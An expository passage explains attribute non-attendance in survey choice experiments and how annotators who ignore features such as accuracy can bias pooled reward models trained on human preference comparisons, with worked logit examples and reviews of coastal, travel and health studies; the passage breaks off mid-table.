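# Annotators who ignore different attributes, and what this does to learned rewards

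## How choice data are turned into weights and rewards

Attribute non-attendance means ignoring one or more features of the options when choosing between them. The term comes from survey research. In a choice experiment, a kind of survey common in transport, marketing, health and environmental economics, each respondent picks the best of two or more options that differ in several features, such as the price and length of a fishing trip. Economists infer from these choices how much each feature matters. Developers of AI chatbots collect data in nearly the same form. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developers use many of these judgments to fit a reward model, which scores any answer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

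Lew and Whitehead (2020), in *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments*, trace the first published investigations of ignored attributes to two studies from 2005. A large literature on detecting ignored attributes in choice experiments has developed since. The standard reward model, by contrast, assumes that everyone who supplied the comparisons weighs the same attributes in the same way.

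### One comparison of two answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many chatbots. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model gave only the name of Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa, said that political positions can change, and advised the user to check recent sources. The user preferred the second answer.

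The answers differ in at least three attributes, or features on which options can differ: accuracy, tone (flat or cautious) and length (two words or 33). The data show only which answer was chosen. Someone who checked the facts would have chosen the second answer, but so would someone who checked nothing and likes a cautious tone or takes length as a sign of effort. Telling these people apart requires a rule that links attributes to choices and more comparisons, including some in which the wrong answer is the long, cautious one.

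### From weights to choice probabilities

The usual rule gives each attribute a weight, a number for how much that attribute moves a person's choice. Write $x_{jk}$ for the level of attribute $k$ in option $j$, and $\beta_k$ for the weight. The option's score is the weighted sum

$$V_j=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k x_{jk},$$

where $K$ is the number of attributes. People do not follow their scores exactly, so economists add a random term to each $V_j$ to stand for whatever they cannot observe, from a passing mood to an attribute that nobody recorded. The person picks the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of picking option $j$ out of $J$ options is the logit formula:

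$$P(j)=\frac{\exp(\lambda V_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{J}\exp(\lambda V_m)}.$$

The symbol $\lambda$ is the scale, which says how consistently the person's choices follow the weights. For the moment let it equal 1. With two options, A and B, dividing top and bottom by $\exp(V_A)$ leaves

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(V_A-V_B))}=\sigma(V_A-V_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is shorthand for the S-shaped function in the middle. Only the difference of the scores matters. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals that difference.

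In an invented example, an annotator has weights of 2 on accuracy, −0.5 on a cautious tone and −0.3 on every ten words of length. The Ramaphosa answer gains 2 for being right, and loses 0.5 for its cautious tone and 0.93 for its 31 extra words. It scores 0.57 higher than the Zuma answer, so the annotator chooses it with a probability of about 64%. If the weight on accuracy were zero and the others stayed the same, the difference would fall to −1.43 and the probability to about 19%.

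Reward models use the same formula under another name. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, given the prompt $x$,

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score, here called the reward. This is the logit formula with two options, and $r$ stands where $V$ stood. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons identify only differences in reward, meaning that even unlimited data would pin down nothing else. Adding ten points to every answer would change no prediction.

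Scale creates a further, more troublesome ambiguity. An annotator with the weights above and a scale of 2 would choose the Ramaphosa answer about 76% of the time, as would one with a scale of 1 and weights twice as large. Analysts can estimate only the product of scale and weight from choice data, so they usually fix the scale at 1 and interpret the ratios between weights. This also makes it risky to compare raw weights across people, since large weights may mean that a person cares a great deal or that they answer carefully.

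Some reward models do let annotators differ in scale. Liu and colleagues describe several that multiply the reward difference by a number for each annotator's reliability. This helps with careless annotators, but it cannot represent someone who ignores a single attribute, because it scales all the weights in proportion instead of setting one to zero. With any positive multiplier, the probability of choosing the Ramaphosa answer stays above 50%, whereas the annotator who ignores accuracy chooses it 19% of the time.

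### Fitting one model to everybody

Given $n$ comparisons, maximum likelihood is the method of choosing the weights under which the observed choices are most probable. For a reward that is a weighted sum of attributes, the quantity to maximise is

$$\ell(\beta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,(x^{w}_{ik}-x^{l}_{ik})\Big),$$

where $x^{w}_{ik}$ and $x^{l}_{ik}$ are the levels of attribute $k$ in the preferred and the rejected answer of comparison $i$. This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the answers. An attribute on which the two answers agree drops out of that comparison and adds nothing to knowledge of its weight.

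At the maximum, the fitted model predicts the same average gap between preferred and rejected answers as in the annotators' choices, for every attribute. If preferred answers were on average twelve words longer than rejected ones, the model also predicts an average gap of twelve words. This match holds across all the comparisons combined, but not necessarily for each annotator.

Developers build a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing its output layer with a component that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number, the score. That representation is a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a small open model), none of which is labelled as accuracy or any other attribute. Training then adjusts the whole network. The reward model's weight on accuracy is therefore implicit. It is the amount by which the score changes when an answer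 becomes accurate and everything else about it stays the same. Survey researchers have an advantage here because they choose the attributes and vary them by design.

The formula for $\ell(\beta)$ has no subscript for the annotator, so a reward model fitted this way is called a pooled reward model. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes the same probability model generates every label, whoever supplies it. Real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward. The next stage of training raises the chatbot's expected score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so an error in a weight affects the chatbot's behaviour. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model, maximises the same Bradley–Terry likelihood and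 so makes the same assumption.

### Weights of zero and the reasons for them

These models represent attribute non-attendance as a weight of zero. A person who ignores accuracy has $\beta_{\text{accuracy}}=0$, so no difference in accuracy changes that person's choice. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026) explain in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* that including such people in the pool pulls the pooled weight towards zero.

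People give an attribute zero weight for several reasons. The simplest is that it does not matter to them. Others care about it but ignore it to save effort. Lew and Whitehead connect this to bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people choose sensibly within limits of time, attention and mental capacity. DeShazo and Fermo argued in 2004 that people examine information until looking further is not worth the effort. Their survey varied the number of options and attributes, and its results favoured this account. Survey economists had long assumed that hard questions only made choices noisier, so they let the scale fall as complexity rose. If DeShazo and Fermo were right, a lower scale poorly describes how difficult comparisons affect choices.

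People may also ignore an attribute because they don't understand it. Veldwijk, Determann and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment*, had 70 Dutch participants think aloud while choosing between vaccines or between prostate-screening programmes, each described by five attributes. Sixteen never used more than two attributes. Nine of them said that only those attributes were important to them. The other seven found it hard to weigh more at once, or did not understand what some attributes meant. In the screening group, only 17% could repeat the questionnaire's definition of unnecessary treatment, and some thought a biopsy was a treatment. An annotator who cannot tell whether an answer on tax law is right is in much the same position. The study was small, and the interviewers' presence may have made participants more diligent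 than they would be alone.

Annotators may also ignore an attribute because its levels are too close together, a cause Veldwijk and colleagues take from earlier research. If every pair of answers differs in accuracy only by a trivial slip, an annotator may ignore accuracy every time and still care a good deal about serious errors. The problem in this case is the choice of comparisons. Finally, a respondent may ignore the price in protest, because they object to paying for clean water at all or do not believe the price on the form.

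All of these can produce the same record of choices, but they call for different treatment once the weight is to count as a preference. Let $s_k$ be the share of people who ignore attribute $k$, $\beta_k$ the weight among those who attend to it, and $\beta_k^{0}$ the weight that the ignorers would hold on reflection. The population's average weight is

$$\bar\beta_k=(1-s_k)\,\beta_k+s_k\,\beta_k^{0}.$$

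Suppose half the annotators ignore accuracy and the other half give it a weight of 2. If those who ignore it are indifferent, their weight $\beta_k^{0}$ is 0 and the average is 1. If they value accuracy as much as the others but ignored it to save effort, the average is 2, and a developer who records them as indifferent will train a chatbot to give up accuracy that these annotators want. For protesters and people who did not understand the attribute, $\beta_k^{0}$ cannot be determined from their choices.

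*Decision heuristic or preference?* measured the size of this effect among 443 managers in Britain's National Health Service, who chose between support services for dealing with concerns about a clinician's performance. The researchers calculated what the managers would pay for four packages of services, first assuming that they ignored attributes to save effort, then assuming that they ignored attributes they didn't value. The effort-saving assumption gave values 1.18 times as high on average. To find out which assumption fitted better, the researchers compared managers who had used the service before with managers who had not. Experience should make the questions easier, so if people ignore attributes to save effort, experienced managers should consider more of them. Instead they considered fewer, with about 5% considering every attribute, compared with 17% of newcomers. In discussion groups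 held before the survey, some managers had also said that they had no use for the advice on offer. These findings are decent evidence that preference explains the gap between the two groups, but they don't show why the newcomers ignored attributes.

*Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* asked respondents directly why they had ignored attributes, and the answers give a more mixed picture. Some said the attribute did not affect them, which the paper argues is a real preference that belongs in the analysis. Others said they had wanted to simplify, but their choices showed that they had not ignored the attribute completely. A third group gave protest-like reasons. A small weight is easily mistaken for zero, but it is valid information about what someone wants, as *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* points out.

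### Models for a population with different weights

To find out which attributes each person ignores, an analyst has to let weights differ between people. Two families of models do this, and both work best on panel data, in which several choices are known to come from the same person.

A latent-class model divides the population into $Q$ groups. Nobody observes which group a person belongs to. The likelihood of everything that person $n$ chose is

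$$L_n=\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\pi_q\prod_{t=1}^{T_n}P(y_{nt}\mid\beta_q).$$

Here $t$ indexes the $T_n$ questions that person $n$ answered, and $y_{nt}$ is the option they chose in question $t$. The vector $\beta_q$ holds the weights of class $q$, and $P(y_{nt}\mid\beta_q)$ is the logit probability of the choice under those weights. The share of the population in class $q$ is $\pi_q$, and the shares add up to 1. Estimation finds the shares and weights that maximize the product of all the $L_n$.

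The product over questions is inside the sum over classes because each person keeps the same weights from one question to the next. If two classes of equal size have the weights from the earlier example, one attends to accuracy and the other ignores it. On comparisons like the South African one, the first class chooses the accurate answer 64% of the time and the second 19%. The chance that a randomly drawn person chooses the accurate answer in two such comparisons is the average of 0.64² and 0.19², or about 22%. If a different random person answered each comparison, the chance would be the square of the overall average, or about 17%. The classes show up in the data as this excess of repeated choices, which can be observed only when people answer more than one question.

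To model non-attendance, researchers usually restrict the classes by setting $\beta_q=\beta\circ\delta_q$, where $\delta_q$ is a list of ones and zeros and $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. All classes then share one set of weights and differ only in which weights are zero. The proportion of people who ignore accuracy is the sum of the shares of all classes with a zero for it. Three attributes allow eight patterns of ones and zeros, and ten allow 1,024, so most analysts fit only a selection. Lew and Whitehead complain that few explain how they chose it. To avoid this selection, Hole proposed in 2011 estimating one probability of attendance per attribute and assuming that attention to each attribute is independent of attention to the others. Ten attributes then need only ten probabilities, but the independence assumption may be false.

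The mixed logit replaces the short list of classes with a distribution of weights over the population:

$$L_n=\int\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T_n}P(y_{nt}\mid\beta)\Big]f(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

The function $f(\beta)$ gives how common each combination of weights is. Analysts choose its general shape, often a normal curve, and estimate its mean and spread. The integral averages the bracketed probability over all the weights the person might have, and software approximates it by drawing many sets of weights from $f$ and averaging the resulting probabilities. The latent-class model is the case where $f$ is concentrated on $Q$ points, as *Attitudes and Latent Class Choice Models using Machine learning* (2023) also notes. The choice of $f$ is important for studying ignored attributes because a normal curve puts no one at exactly zero, so it represents people who ignore accuracy as people with small weights,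 some of them negative. Gilbride, Allenby and Brazell dealt with this in 2006 by concentrating part of the distribution very near zero.

Both likelihoods multiply probabilities across a person's answers, which is correct only if the answers are independent given the weights. *Preserve or retreat?* (2019), a study of coastline protection in New South Wales, acknowledges that this may be a strong assumption, since respondents answer similar questions in quick succession. The assumption fails if people tire or pick up a habit partway through, or if an annotator checks facts in the morning but stops after lunch.

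Anyone who trains a reward model on such choices faces four questions. How common is it for people to ignore attributes? What does a reward model learn when it is trained on everyone's choices together and many of those people ignore some attributes? Can latent-class and mixed-logit models recover the subgroups from the data developers collect? When the subgroups want different things, how should a developer combine their weights into the single score used to train the chatbot?

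## Two coastal surveys in which respondents ignored attributes

The longest record of people ignoring attributes comes from choice experiments. Hindsley and colleagues recently added to it by fitting two models to each of two surveys about the coast of the south-eastern United States. One model pooled all respondents, and the other put people who ignore the attributes in a separate class. Comparing the models gives an estimate of the size of that class and of how pooling its members with everyone else changed the weights.

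### What the respondents saw

Sarasota Bay is an estuary on the Gulf coast of Florida. In the survey, 906 members of an internet panel, all from the surrounding region, voted on plans for managing the bay. Respondents answered four questions each, choosing every time between current conditions at no cost and two improvement plans. Each plan had six attributes: the amounts of wetland, oyster bed and seagrass it would add over five years, the number of artificial reef domes it would install, the number of waterside parks it would open, and a one-time tax of between $5 and $350 per household.

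The second survey, from Liese and Carter (2017), *The Economic Value of Changes in Harvest Regulations to Anglers*, was mailed to people who fish in the sea off Georgia and the Carolinas. Hindsley and colleagues used the answers of 485 anglers about charter boat trips. In each question, the angler had to choose between two trips. The trips differed in the fee ($400 to $1,400), the length of the day, the size of the boat, whether the captain had a known reputation, and the bag limits (the number of fish of each kind that an angler may keep). Anglers answered about five questions on average.

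### Asking people and inferring from their choices

The first researchers to study ignored attributes in a choice experiment asked people about them. Hensher, Rose and Greene, in *The implications of Willingness to Pay of Respondents Ignoring Specific Attributes* (2005), used interviews in which Sydney car commuters chose between trips and then said which attributes they had ignored. They set each person's weights on the ignored attributes to zero and fitted the model again. Hensher (2004), in *Information Processing Strategies in Stated Choice Studies*, apparently an early draft of the same work, gives figures from 502 interviews. Even among commuters who saw only three attributes, 39% said they had ignored the cost and 42% the uncertainty of the travel time. The model that assumed full attention overstated the value of saving travel time by 6% to 44%, depending on the kind of traffic. For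 free-flowing traffic, the value fell from $11.18 an hour to $9.39 once the model accounted for the commuters' statements.

People may misremember what they ignored, or say that they ignored something to which they gave a little weight. Researchers can instead infer what people ignored from their choices. Someone who ignores the tax will accept a $350 plan as readily as a $5 plan, and over several questions this pattern shows in their answers. *Modelling attribute non-attendance in choice experiments for rural landscape valuation* (Scarpa, Gilbride and colleagues, 2009) took this approach with a survey on Irish landscapes. Allowing for ignored attributes improved the fit, and respondents tended to ignore two of them, one of which was probably the cost. One of the paper's two models has become the most common way of inferring non-attendance, and Hindsley and colleagues also use it.

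### The equality-constrained latent-class model

The model is a latent-class model in which every class has the same weights except where a weight is zero. With only two attributes, wetlands and tax, it has four classes:

| Class | Weight on wetlands | Weight on tax |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to both | $\beta_{\text{wet}}$ | $\beta_{\text{tax}}$ |
| Ignores the tax | $\beta_{\text{wet}}$ | 0 |
| Ignores wetlands | 0 | $\beta_{\text{tax}}$ |
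| Ignores both | 0 | 0 |

The equality constraint is that $\beta_{\text{wet}}$ stands for the same number wherever it appears, and so does $\beta_{\text{tax}}$.

The analyst fixes the pattern of zeros for each class, and maximum likelihood then estimates the shared weights and the class shares together.

At no point does the model assign anyone to a class. Afterwards, however, Bayes' rule gives the probability that respondent $n$, with answers $y_n$, belongs to class $q$:

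$$P(q\mid y_n)=\frac{\pi_q\prod_t P(y_{nt}\mid\beta_q)}{\sum_{r}\pi_r\prod_t P(y_{nt}\mid\beta_r)}.$$

The constraint keeps the number of weights small and gives the classes a clear meaning, since they differ only in which attributes their members ignore. It also means that no class fits someone who considers the tax but cares about it less than others do. The model may classify such a person as ignoring the tax, so critics suspect that the inferred shares are too high.

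With $k$ attributes there are $2^k$ patterns of zeros, so the six attributes of the Sarasota survey allow 64 classes. Lew and Whitehead note that version 6 of NLOGIT, the program that Hindsley and colleagues used, can fit the complete set only for four attributes or fewer. In 2013 Lagarde proposed a stepwise procedure for choosing among the possible classes. It starts with one class for respondents who attend to every attribute and, for each attribute, one class for those who ignore only that attribute. The analyst drops any class whose share is statistically indistinguishable from zero, adds classes with new combinations of zeros, and repeats until every combination has been tried.

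Hindsley and colleagues chose a much simpler version with two classes. People in the first attend to all the attributes, and people in the second ignore all of them. Compared with the pooled model, this adds only one number to estimate, the share $s$ of the second class. For an angler who answered $T$ questions, each with two trips, the likelihood is

$$L_n=(1-s)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_{nt}\mid\beta)+s\left(\tfrac12\right)^{T},$$

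because someone with weights of zero is equally likely to choose either trip.

Suppose that each angler answers five questions, that 45% of anglers ignore every attribute, and that in each question the others would choose one particular trip 80% of the time. An angler who picks that trip all five times has a 93% probability of being in the attentive class. For one who picks it three times, the probability is 44%. The model can therefore estimate the size of a class fairly well without reliably identifying its members.

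### How the weights and the willingness to pay changed

The non-attending class made up 24% of respondents in the Sarasota survey (26% in the article's table) and 45% in the fishing survey. In both surveys, the two-class model fitted better by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Nearly all the weights moved away from zero.

Economists turn weights into willingness to pay, the amount of money that would exactly offset one more unit of an attribute:

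$$\text{WTP}_k=-\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{cost}}}.$$

The division also cancels the scale, so these amounts can be compared between models. The table gives the change in each weight and the resulting willingness to pay, calculated from the estimates of Hindsley and colleagues.

| Attribute | Two-class weight divided by pooled weight | WTP, pooled | WTP, two-class | Change in WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
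| **Sarasota Bay** | | | | |
| Tax | 1.51 | | | |
| Wetlands | 1.20 | $23.19 | $18.45 | −20% |
| Oyster beds | 1.25 | $99.36 | $82.16 | −17% |
| Seagrass | 1.26 | $5.02 | $4.20 | −16% |
| Artificial reefs | 1.28 | $4.69 | $3.98 | −15% |
| Parks | 1.24 | $123.94 | $101.40 | −18% |
| **Charter fishing** | | | | |
| Fee | 1.58 | | | |
| Full-day trip | 1.25 | $423.93 | $338.02 | −20% |
| Larger boat | 0.96 | $35.10 | $21.46 | −39% |
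| Captain with known reputation | 2.16 | $372.41 | $513.06 | +38% |
| Dolphinfish limit | 1.80 | $19.03 | $21.77 | +14% |
| Red snapper limit | 1.84 | $20.89 | $24.53 | +17% |
| Grouper limit | 2.00 | $33.19 | $42.29 | +27% |
| King mackerel limit | 1.17 | $22.11 | $16.46 | −26% |

Willingness to pay for an attribute is the weight on that attribute divided by the weight on its cost, so it rises only when the attribute's weight grows by the larger factor. In Sarasota the weight on wetlands grew by a factor of 1.20 and the weight on the tax by a factor of 1.51, so the value of wetlands fell by about a fifth (1.20/1.51 ≈ 0.80). In the fishing survey the weight on the grouper limit doubled and the weight on the fee grew by a factor of 1.58, so the value of being allowed another grouper rose by 27% (2.00/1.58 ≈ 1.27).

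Ratios of weights also matter in a reward model, even though annotators who compare chatbot answers pay no tax or fee. For example, how much extra politeness makes up for a factual error depends on the weight of politeness relative to that of accuracy. If pooling shrinks the two weights by different factors, the reward model's trade-off between politeness and accuracy will be wrong.

The evidence for these shifts is weaker than the table may suggest. In Sarasota the five environmental weights grew by similar factors, so the fall in willingness to pay comes almost entirely from the weight on the tax, the least precisely estimated of the six. In the fishing survey the value of a grouper rose by about $9, but the standard error of the new estimate, a measure of its likely sampling error, is about $12. Hindsley and colleagues report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance. An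 earlier re-analysis of three coastal studies, *Accounting for Attribute Non-attendance in Three Previously Published Choice Studies* (Petrolia and Hwang, 2020), also found no consistent pattern in how the weights changed.

Large changes in these ratios are also odd under the two-class model. If 45% of anglers really chose at random and the others all shared one set of weights, pooling them would pull every weight towards zero by roughly the same factor, and the ratios would hardly change. In the fishing survey, the factors range from 0.96 to 2.16. Sampling error explains some of this spread. The rest may come from people who ignore some attributes and use others, or from a difference in tastes between the anglers classified as attentive and those classified as choosing at random.

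The results also depend on how the analyst counts people in the non-attending class. The amounts in the table use only the attentive class's weights. Lew and Whitehead describe another common practice, which multiplies these amounts by the share of people who attend, and so assumes that the others would pay nothing. A grouper would then be worth about $23, which is below the pooled estimate of $33 instead of 27% above it. The figure for wetlands would drop from $18.45 to about $14. Which practice is right depends on why people ignored the attributes, and the choices in these two surveys cannot show that.

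### What the non-attending class contains

The model has only two classes, anglers who attended to every attribute and anglers who attended to none, so it has no class for an angler who looked only at the fee. The 45% in the second class is therefore not the share of anglers who ignored the fee, or the share who ignored bag limits.

A class with every weight at zero is also indistinguishable from a class that answers at random. Malone and Lusk (2018), in *A simple diagnostic measure of inattention bias in discrete choice models*, fit the same kind of class and call its size the random response share. They propose it as a general measure of inattention and check it against a trap question, which catches respondents who are not reading. In the logit formula, setting the scale to zero has the same effect as setting all the weights to zero, so the two-class model is more like the reward models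 that give each annotator a reliability score than like a model of people who overlook one attribute.

The Sarasota model includes a constant, which makes one kind of option more or less attractive whatever its attributes. Hindsley and colleagues write that all the coefficients are zero in the non-attending class, but they do not mention the constant. If the constant stayed in the model, people in this class could be choosing consistently, for example by always voting for current conditions. Some might oppose the whole programme, and so have a clear preference without needing to study the details.

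Hindsley and colleagues present the two-class model as a first step and do not claim it is the best model for either survey. The Sarasota respondents also reported which attributes they ignored, but using these reports did not change the estimates of willingness to pay. Hindsley, Landry and Morgan (2020) had also found no significant effect when they used such reports from another sample that took the same survey.

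Estimating how often respondents ignore a particular attribute requires more classes. Li and Ando used four in a 2023 study of prairie grassland restoration. They found that 40% of respondents ignored only the cost, 14% ignored only the scope (the size of the improvement) and 11% ignored both. In total, 51% ignored the cost and 25% the scope. In a 2025 study of Great Lakes fisheries, Whitehead, Howard and Cornicelli found that 25% ignored the cost and 42% the scope. Two surveys with similar overall inattention can therefore differ in which attributes respondents ignore, and a single share for the non-attending class would not show this.

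### How common non-attendance is

Hindsley and colleagues summarise three reviews of the literature. The broadest figures come from an unpublished review by Petrolia and Hwang of 32 articles that appeared between 2008 and 2023:

| Group | Average share of respondents | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to every attribute | 47% | 6% to 100% |
| Ignore at least one attribute other than cost | 42% | 0% to 85% |
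| Ignore the cost | 30% | 0% to 78% |

On average, fewer than half of respondents considered every attribute. The ranges are so wide that the average is a poor predictor of the share in any new survey.

A review by Gonçalves, Lourenço-Gomes and Pinto (2022) gives much higher rates. Across 20 environmental studies, between 60% and 90% of respondents ignored the cost. In 45% of the studies, allowing for non-attendance improved the fit and cut willingness to pay by about half, while a fifth found no difference. The two reviews cover different articles, but such a large gap suggests the rates depend heavily on the survey and the method of detection. In the third review, Lew and Whitehead found ten articles that allowed a clean comparison, in which models that assumed full attention overstated willingness to pay. A likely reason is that many respondents ignored the cost, which pulls the weight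 on cost towards zero. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by that weight, so every estimate comes out too large.

These reviews cover articles that set out to study non-attendance, and researchers may be more likely to write such an article when they find a lot of it. To see what the rest of the field does, Hindsley and colleagues searched six leading journals of environmental and resource economics for choice experiments published between 2021 and 2025. They found 70 articles whose data would have supported a test:

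| Treatment of non-attendance | Articles |
|---|---|
| Did not mention it | 48 |
| Only mentioned it | 9 |
| Reported a check, such as respondents' own statements | 8 |
| Included it in the analysis | 5 |

Of the last five, one dropped the respondents who had ignored attributes, and only two (the prairie and Great Lakes studies) made a model of non-attendance a main part of the analysis. Hindsley and colleagues suspect that most of the other researchers never considered the problem, though they allow that some may have tried such a model and found little effect. If some did, the published averages are too high for choice experiments in general. The averages are an even less certain guide to AI feedback, because survey respondents see a short list of labelled attributes, while an annotator has to find the attributes in two pieces of running text and may not notice that the answers differ in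 accuracy.

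## A travel survey that separated ignoring from caring little

Many of the high published rates of non-attendance come from constrained latent-class models, which assume that each person gives an attribute either its full weight or none. If these models classify people who care a little about an attribute as ignoring it, non-attendance is rarer than those rates suggest.

### How small weights become zeros

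Suppose half of a large group of annotators give accuracy a weight of 2 and the other half give it a weight of 0.4, so nobody ignores it. Each annotator compares two pairs of answers, and the answers within each pair differ only in accuracy, by one unit. The first half choose the more accurate answer 88% of the time and the second half 60%.

An analyst then fits a model with two classes, one with a weight of zero and one whose weight is estimated. The best fit puts 26% of the annotators in the zero class and gives the rest a weight of 1.53. This model reproduces exactly how many annotators choose the accurate answer twice, once or never, so the mistake can't be detected from these data. Asking more questions makes the estimate worse, as the zero class grows towards 50%. This happens because people who choose the accurate answer 60% of the time behave more like people who choose it 50% of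 the time than like people who choose it 88% of the time. The analyst can fix this by estimating the weights of both classes, which requires at least three questions per annotator.

The error in the average weight is smaller. The true average is 1.2, and the model fitted to two questions implies 0.74 × 1.53, or about 1.14. But a developer who believes that the 26% ignored accuracy only to save effort would give them the full weight of 1.53 too, raising the average to 1.53.

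### Three surveys without the forced zero

Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues made this objection to the constrained model in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (2013) and tested it on three online surveys. In the first, 368 British rail and bus commuters each answered ten questions about possible trips. In the second, 996 British rail commuters answered eight, and in the third, 915 people answered ten questions about flights for the airline LAN. The surveys had 18 attributes in total.

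The researchers first replaced the zero with a second estimated weight. If people had ignored an attribute, this weight should have been close to zero, but for 13 of the 18 attributes it was clearly different from zero. In the first survey, for example, the model with the weight fixed at zero implied that 44% of commuters ignored the fare. The model that estimated both weights gave 52% of commuters a weight of −0.85 per pound and the others a weight of −11.7. The first group cares much less about the fare, but taking a pound off the price still more than doubles their odds of choosing a trip.

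Their second test kept a zero class for each attribute and let the weights of everyone else vary continuously, as in a mixed logit. All 18 shares fell:

| Survey and attribute | Share ignoring it, constrained model | Share ignoring it, other weights vary |
|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus: fare | 44% | 0% |
| Rail and bus: travel time | 53% | 0% |
| Rail and bus: crowding | 79% | 0% |
| Rail: fare | 39% | 16% |
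| Rail: travel time | 42% | 11% |
| Rail: free Wi-Fi | 94% | 80% |
| Flights: fare | 25% | 9% |
| Flights: refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |
| Average of all 18 attributes | 57% | 30% |

The log-likelihood, the measure of fit that maximum likelihood maximises, also suggests that people differ mostly by degree. Letting weights vary between people, instead of giving everyone the same weights, raised it by 704, 993 and 750 points in the three surveys. Adding the zero classes raised it by a further 10, 46 and 51 points. These smaller gains are statistically significant, but the zeros explain far less than ordinary differences in taste.

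The second test may also undercount people who ignore attributes. Hess and colleagues described the varying weights with a lognormal curve, which never reaches zero but can place many people very near it. The curve can therefore count some people who ignore the attribute as caring a little, and they acknowledge that another curve would have given different shares. The first test has a similar weakness. If only a few people ignore the fare, a class with a freely estimated fare weight will group them with people who care a little, and that weight will differ from zero.

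### Travel diaries and a grid of 2,048 classes

Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, avoided choosing a curve and used real trips instead of hypothetical ones. In 2000, members of more than 15,000 households in the San Francisco Bay Area kept a diary of everything they did over two days. The researchers took 30,166 round trips to work or school by 17,700 people from these diaries, and modelled the choice between car, public transport, bicycle and walking. The attributes were the cost and the times spent in a vehicle, waiting, walking and cycling. A regional travel model supplied the times and costs, including those for the modes people did not use.

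The method gives each of the four time weights four possible values, and gives a person's general liking for public transport, walking and cycling two possible values each. The combinations form a grid of 4⁴ × 2³ = 2,048 points, each of which is a class. The algorithm starts from a guess and calculates how probable each class is for each person, given that person's trips. It then uses these probabilities to update the class shares and the values on the grid, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. A value can therefore end up at zero, but it doesn't have to. Vij and Krueger required all time weights to be zero or negative, reasoning that a longer journey should not make a mode more attractive.

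The model gives cost the same weight in every class, so each time weight converts directly into dollars per hour. The table shows the four estimated values for each kind of time, for a household with the median income, and the share of people at each value.

| Kind of time | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a vehicle | $33.30 (25%) | $24.30 (27%) | $13.60 (25%) | $0.80 (23%) |
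| Walking | $46.40 (32%) | $29.60 (33%) | $15.50 (24%) | $0.70 (11%) |
| Cycling | $169.00 (28%) | $66.20 (27%) | $42.30 (24%) | $5.20 (20%) |
| Waiting | $16.30 (28%) | $13.00 (25%) | $5.70 (24%) | $0.00 (23%) |

Waiting time is the only attribute that some people, 23% of the sample, value at zero. For the other three, even the lowest value differs from zero by more than chance would explain, so Vij and Krueger conclude that everyone took them into account. Yet someone who would pay 80 cents to save an hour in traffic hardly differs in practice from someone who would pay nothing. A model that allowed only a full weight or zero would probably have counted most of that 23% as ignoring travel time. Part of the disagreement over rates is therefore about how small a weight counts as ignoring an attribute.

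Even the group at zero may exist only because the model constrained the signs of the weights. When Vij and Krueger allowed weights of either sign, the estimate for these 23% was −$2.00 an hour, which implies that they preferred longer waits. The difference from zero was statistically significant. Vij and Krueger leave the interpretation to the analyst. An analyst who accepts that some people like waiting would conclude that nobody in the sample ignored it, while one who finds this implausible can treat the zero as evidence of non-attendance. The calculated waiting times may also be wrong, or may stand in for some attractive feature of a service that the data do not record.

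Vij and Krueger contrast their result with much higher rates from constrained models. In the Irish landscape survey by Scarpa and colleagues, for example, as many as 90% of respondents may have ignored the cost. This comparison is unfair because a model with one cost weight for all classes cannot detect people who ignore the cost. Travel time is a better comparison. The constrained model estimated that 53% of British commuters in one survey and 42% in the other ignored it, while the grid estimated that nobody in the Bay Area ignored time in a vehicle. The two places differ in many ways, but Hess and colleagues reduced the British estimates to 0% and 11% using the same data, so much of the gap must come from the model.

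The size of the waiting group is uncertain. The diaries average only 1.7 trips per person, and the weights on waiting time are the least precise of the four, with standard errors a third to a half as large as the weights themselves. The four shares for waiting time are also close to a quarter each. An arbitrary starting guess over 2,048 classes would give about the same shares, so the data may have done little to change them. The grid predicted 3,440 held-out trips better than a mixed logit did, but the usual penalties for complexity favour the mixed logit, which has 36 parameters to the grid's 2,090.

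### Asking people what they ignored

Asking respondents which attributes they ignored seems to offer a way around these difficulties. Hess and Hensher (2010) compared such statements with actual choices in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*. In Sydney, 205 drivers each chose 16 times between their current route and two alternatives, and then said which of five attributes they had ignored. The researchers estimated separate weights for the drivers who said they had ignored an attribute, instead of setting those weights to zero.

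They also used the choices alone to infer which attributes each driver had ignored. After fitting a mixed logit, they used Bayes' rule to work out which weights were likely for each driver, given that driver's 16 choices. If the standard deviation of a driver's likely weights for an attribute was more than twice their mean, they counted the driver as ignoring that attribute.

| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Inferred to ignore it | Both | Weight among those who said they ignored it | Weight among the others |
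|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing time | 12.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | −0.093 | −0.081 |
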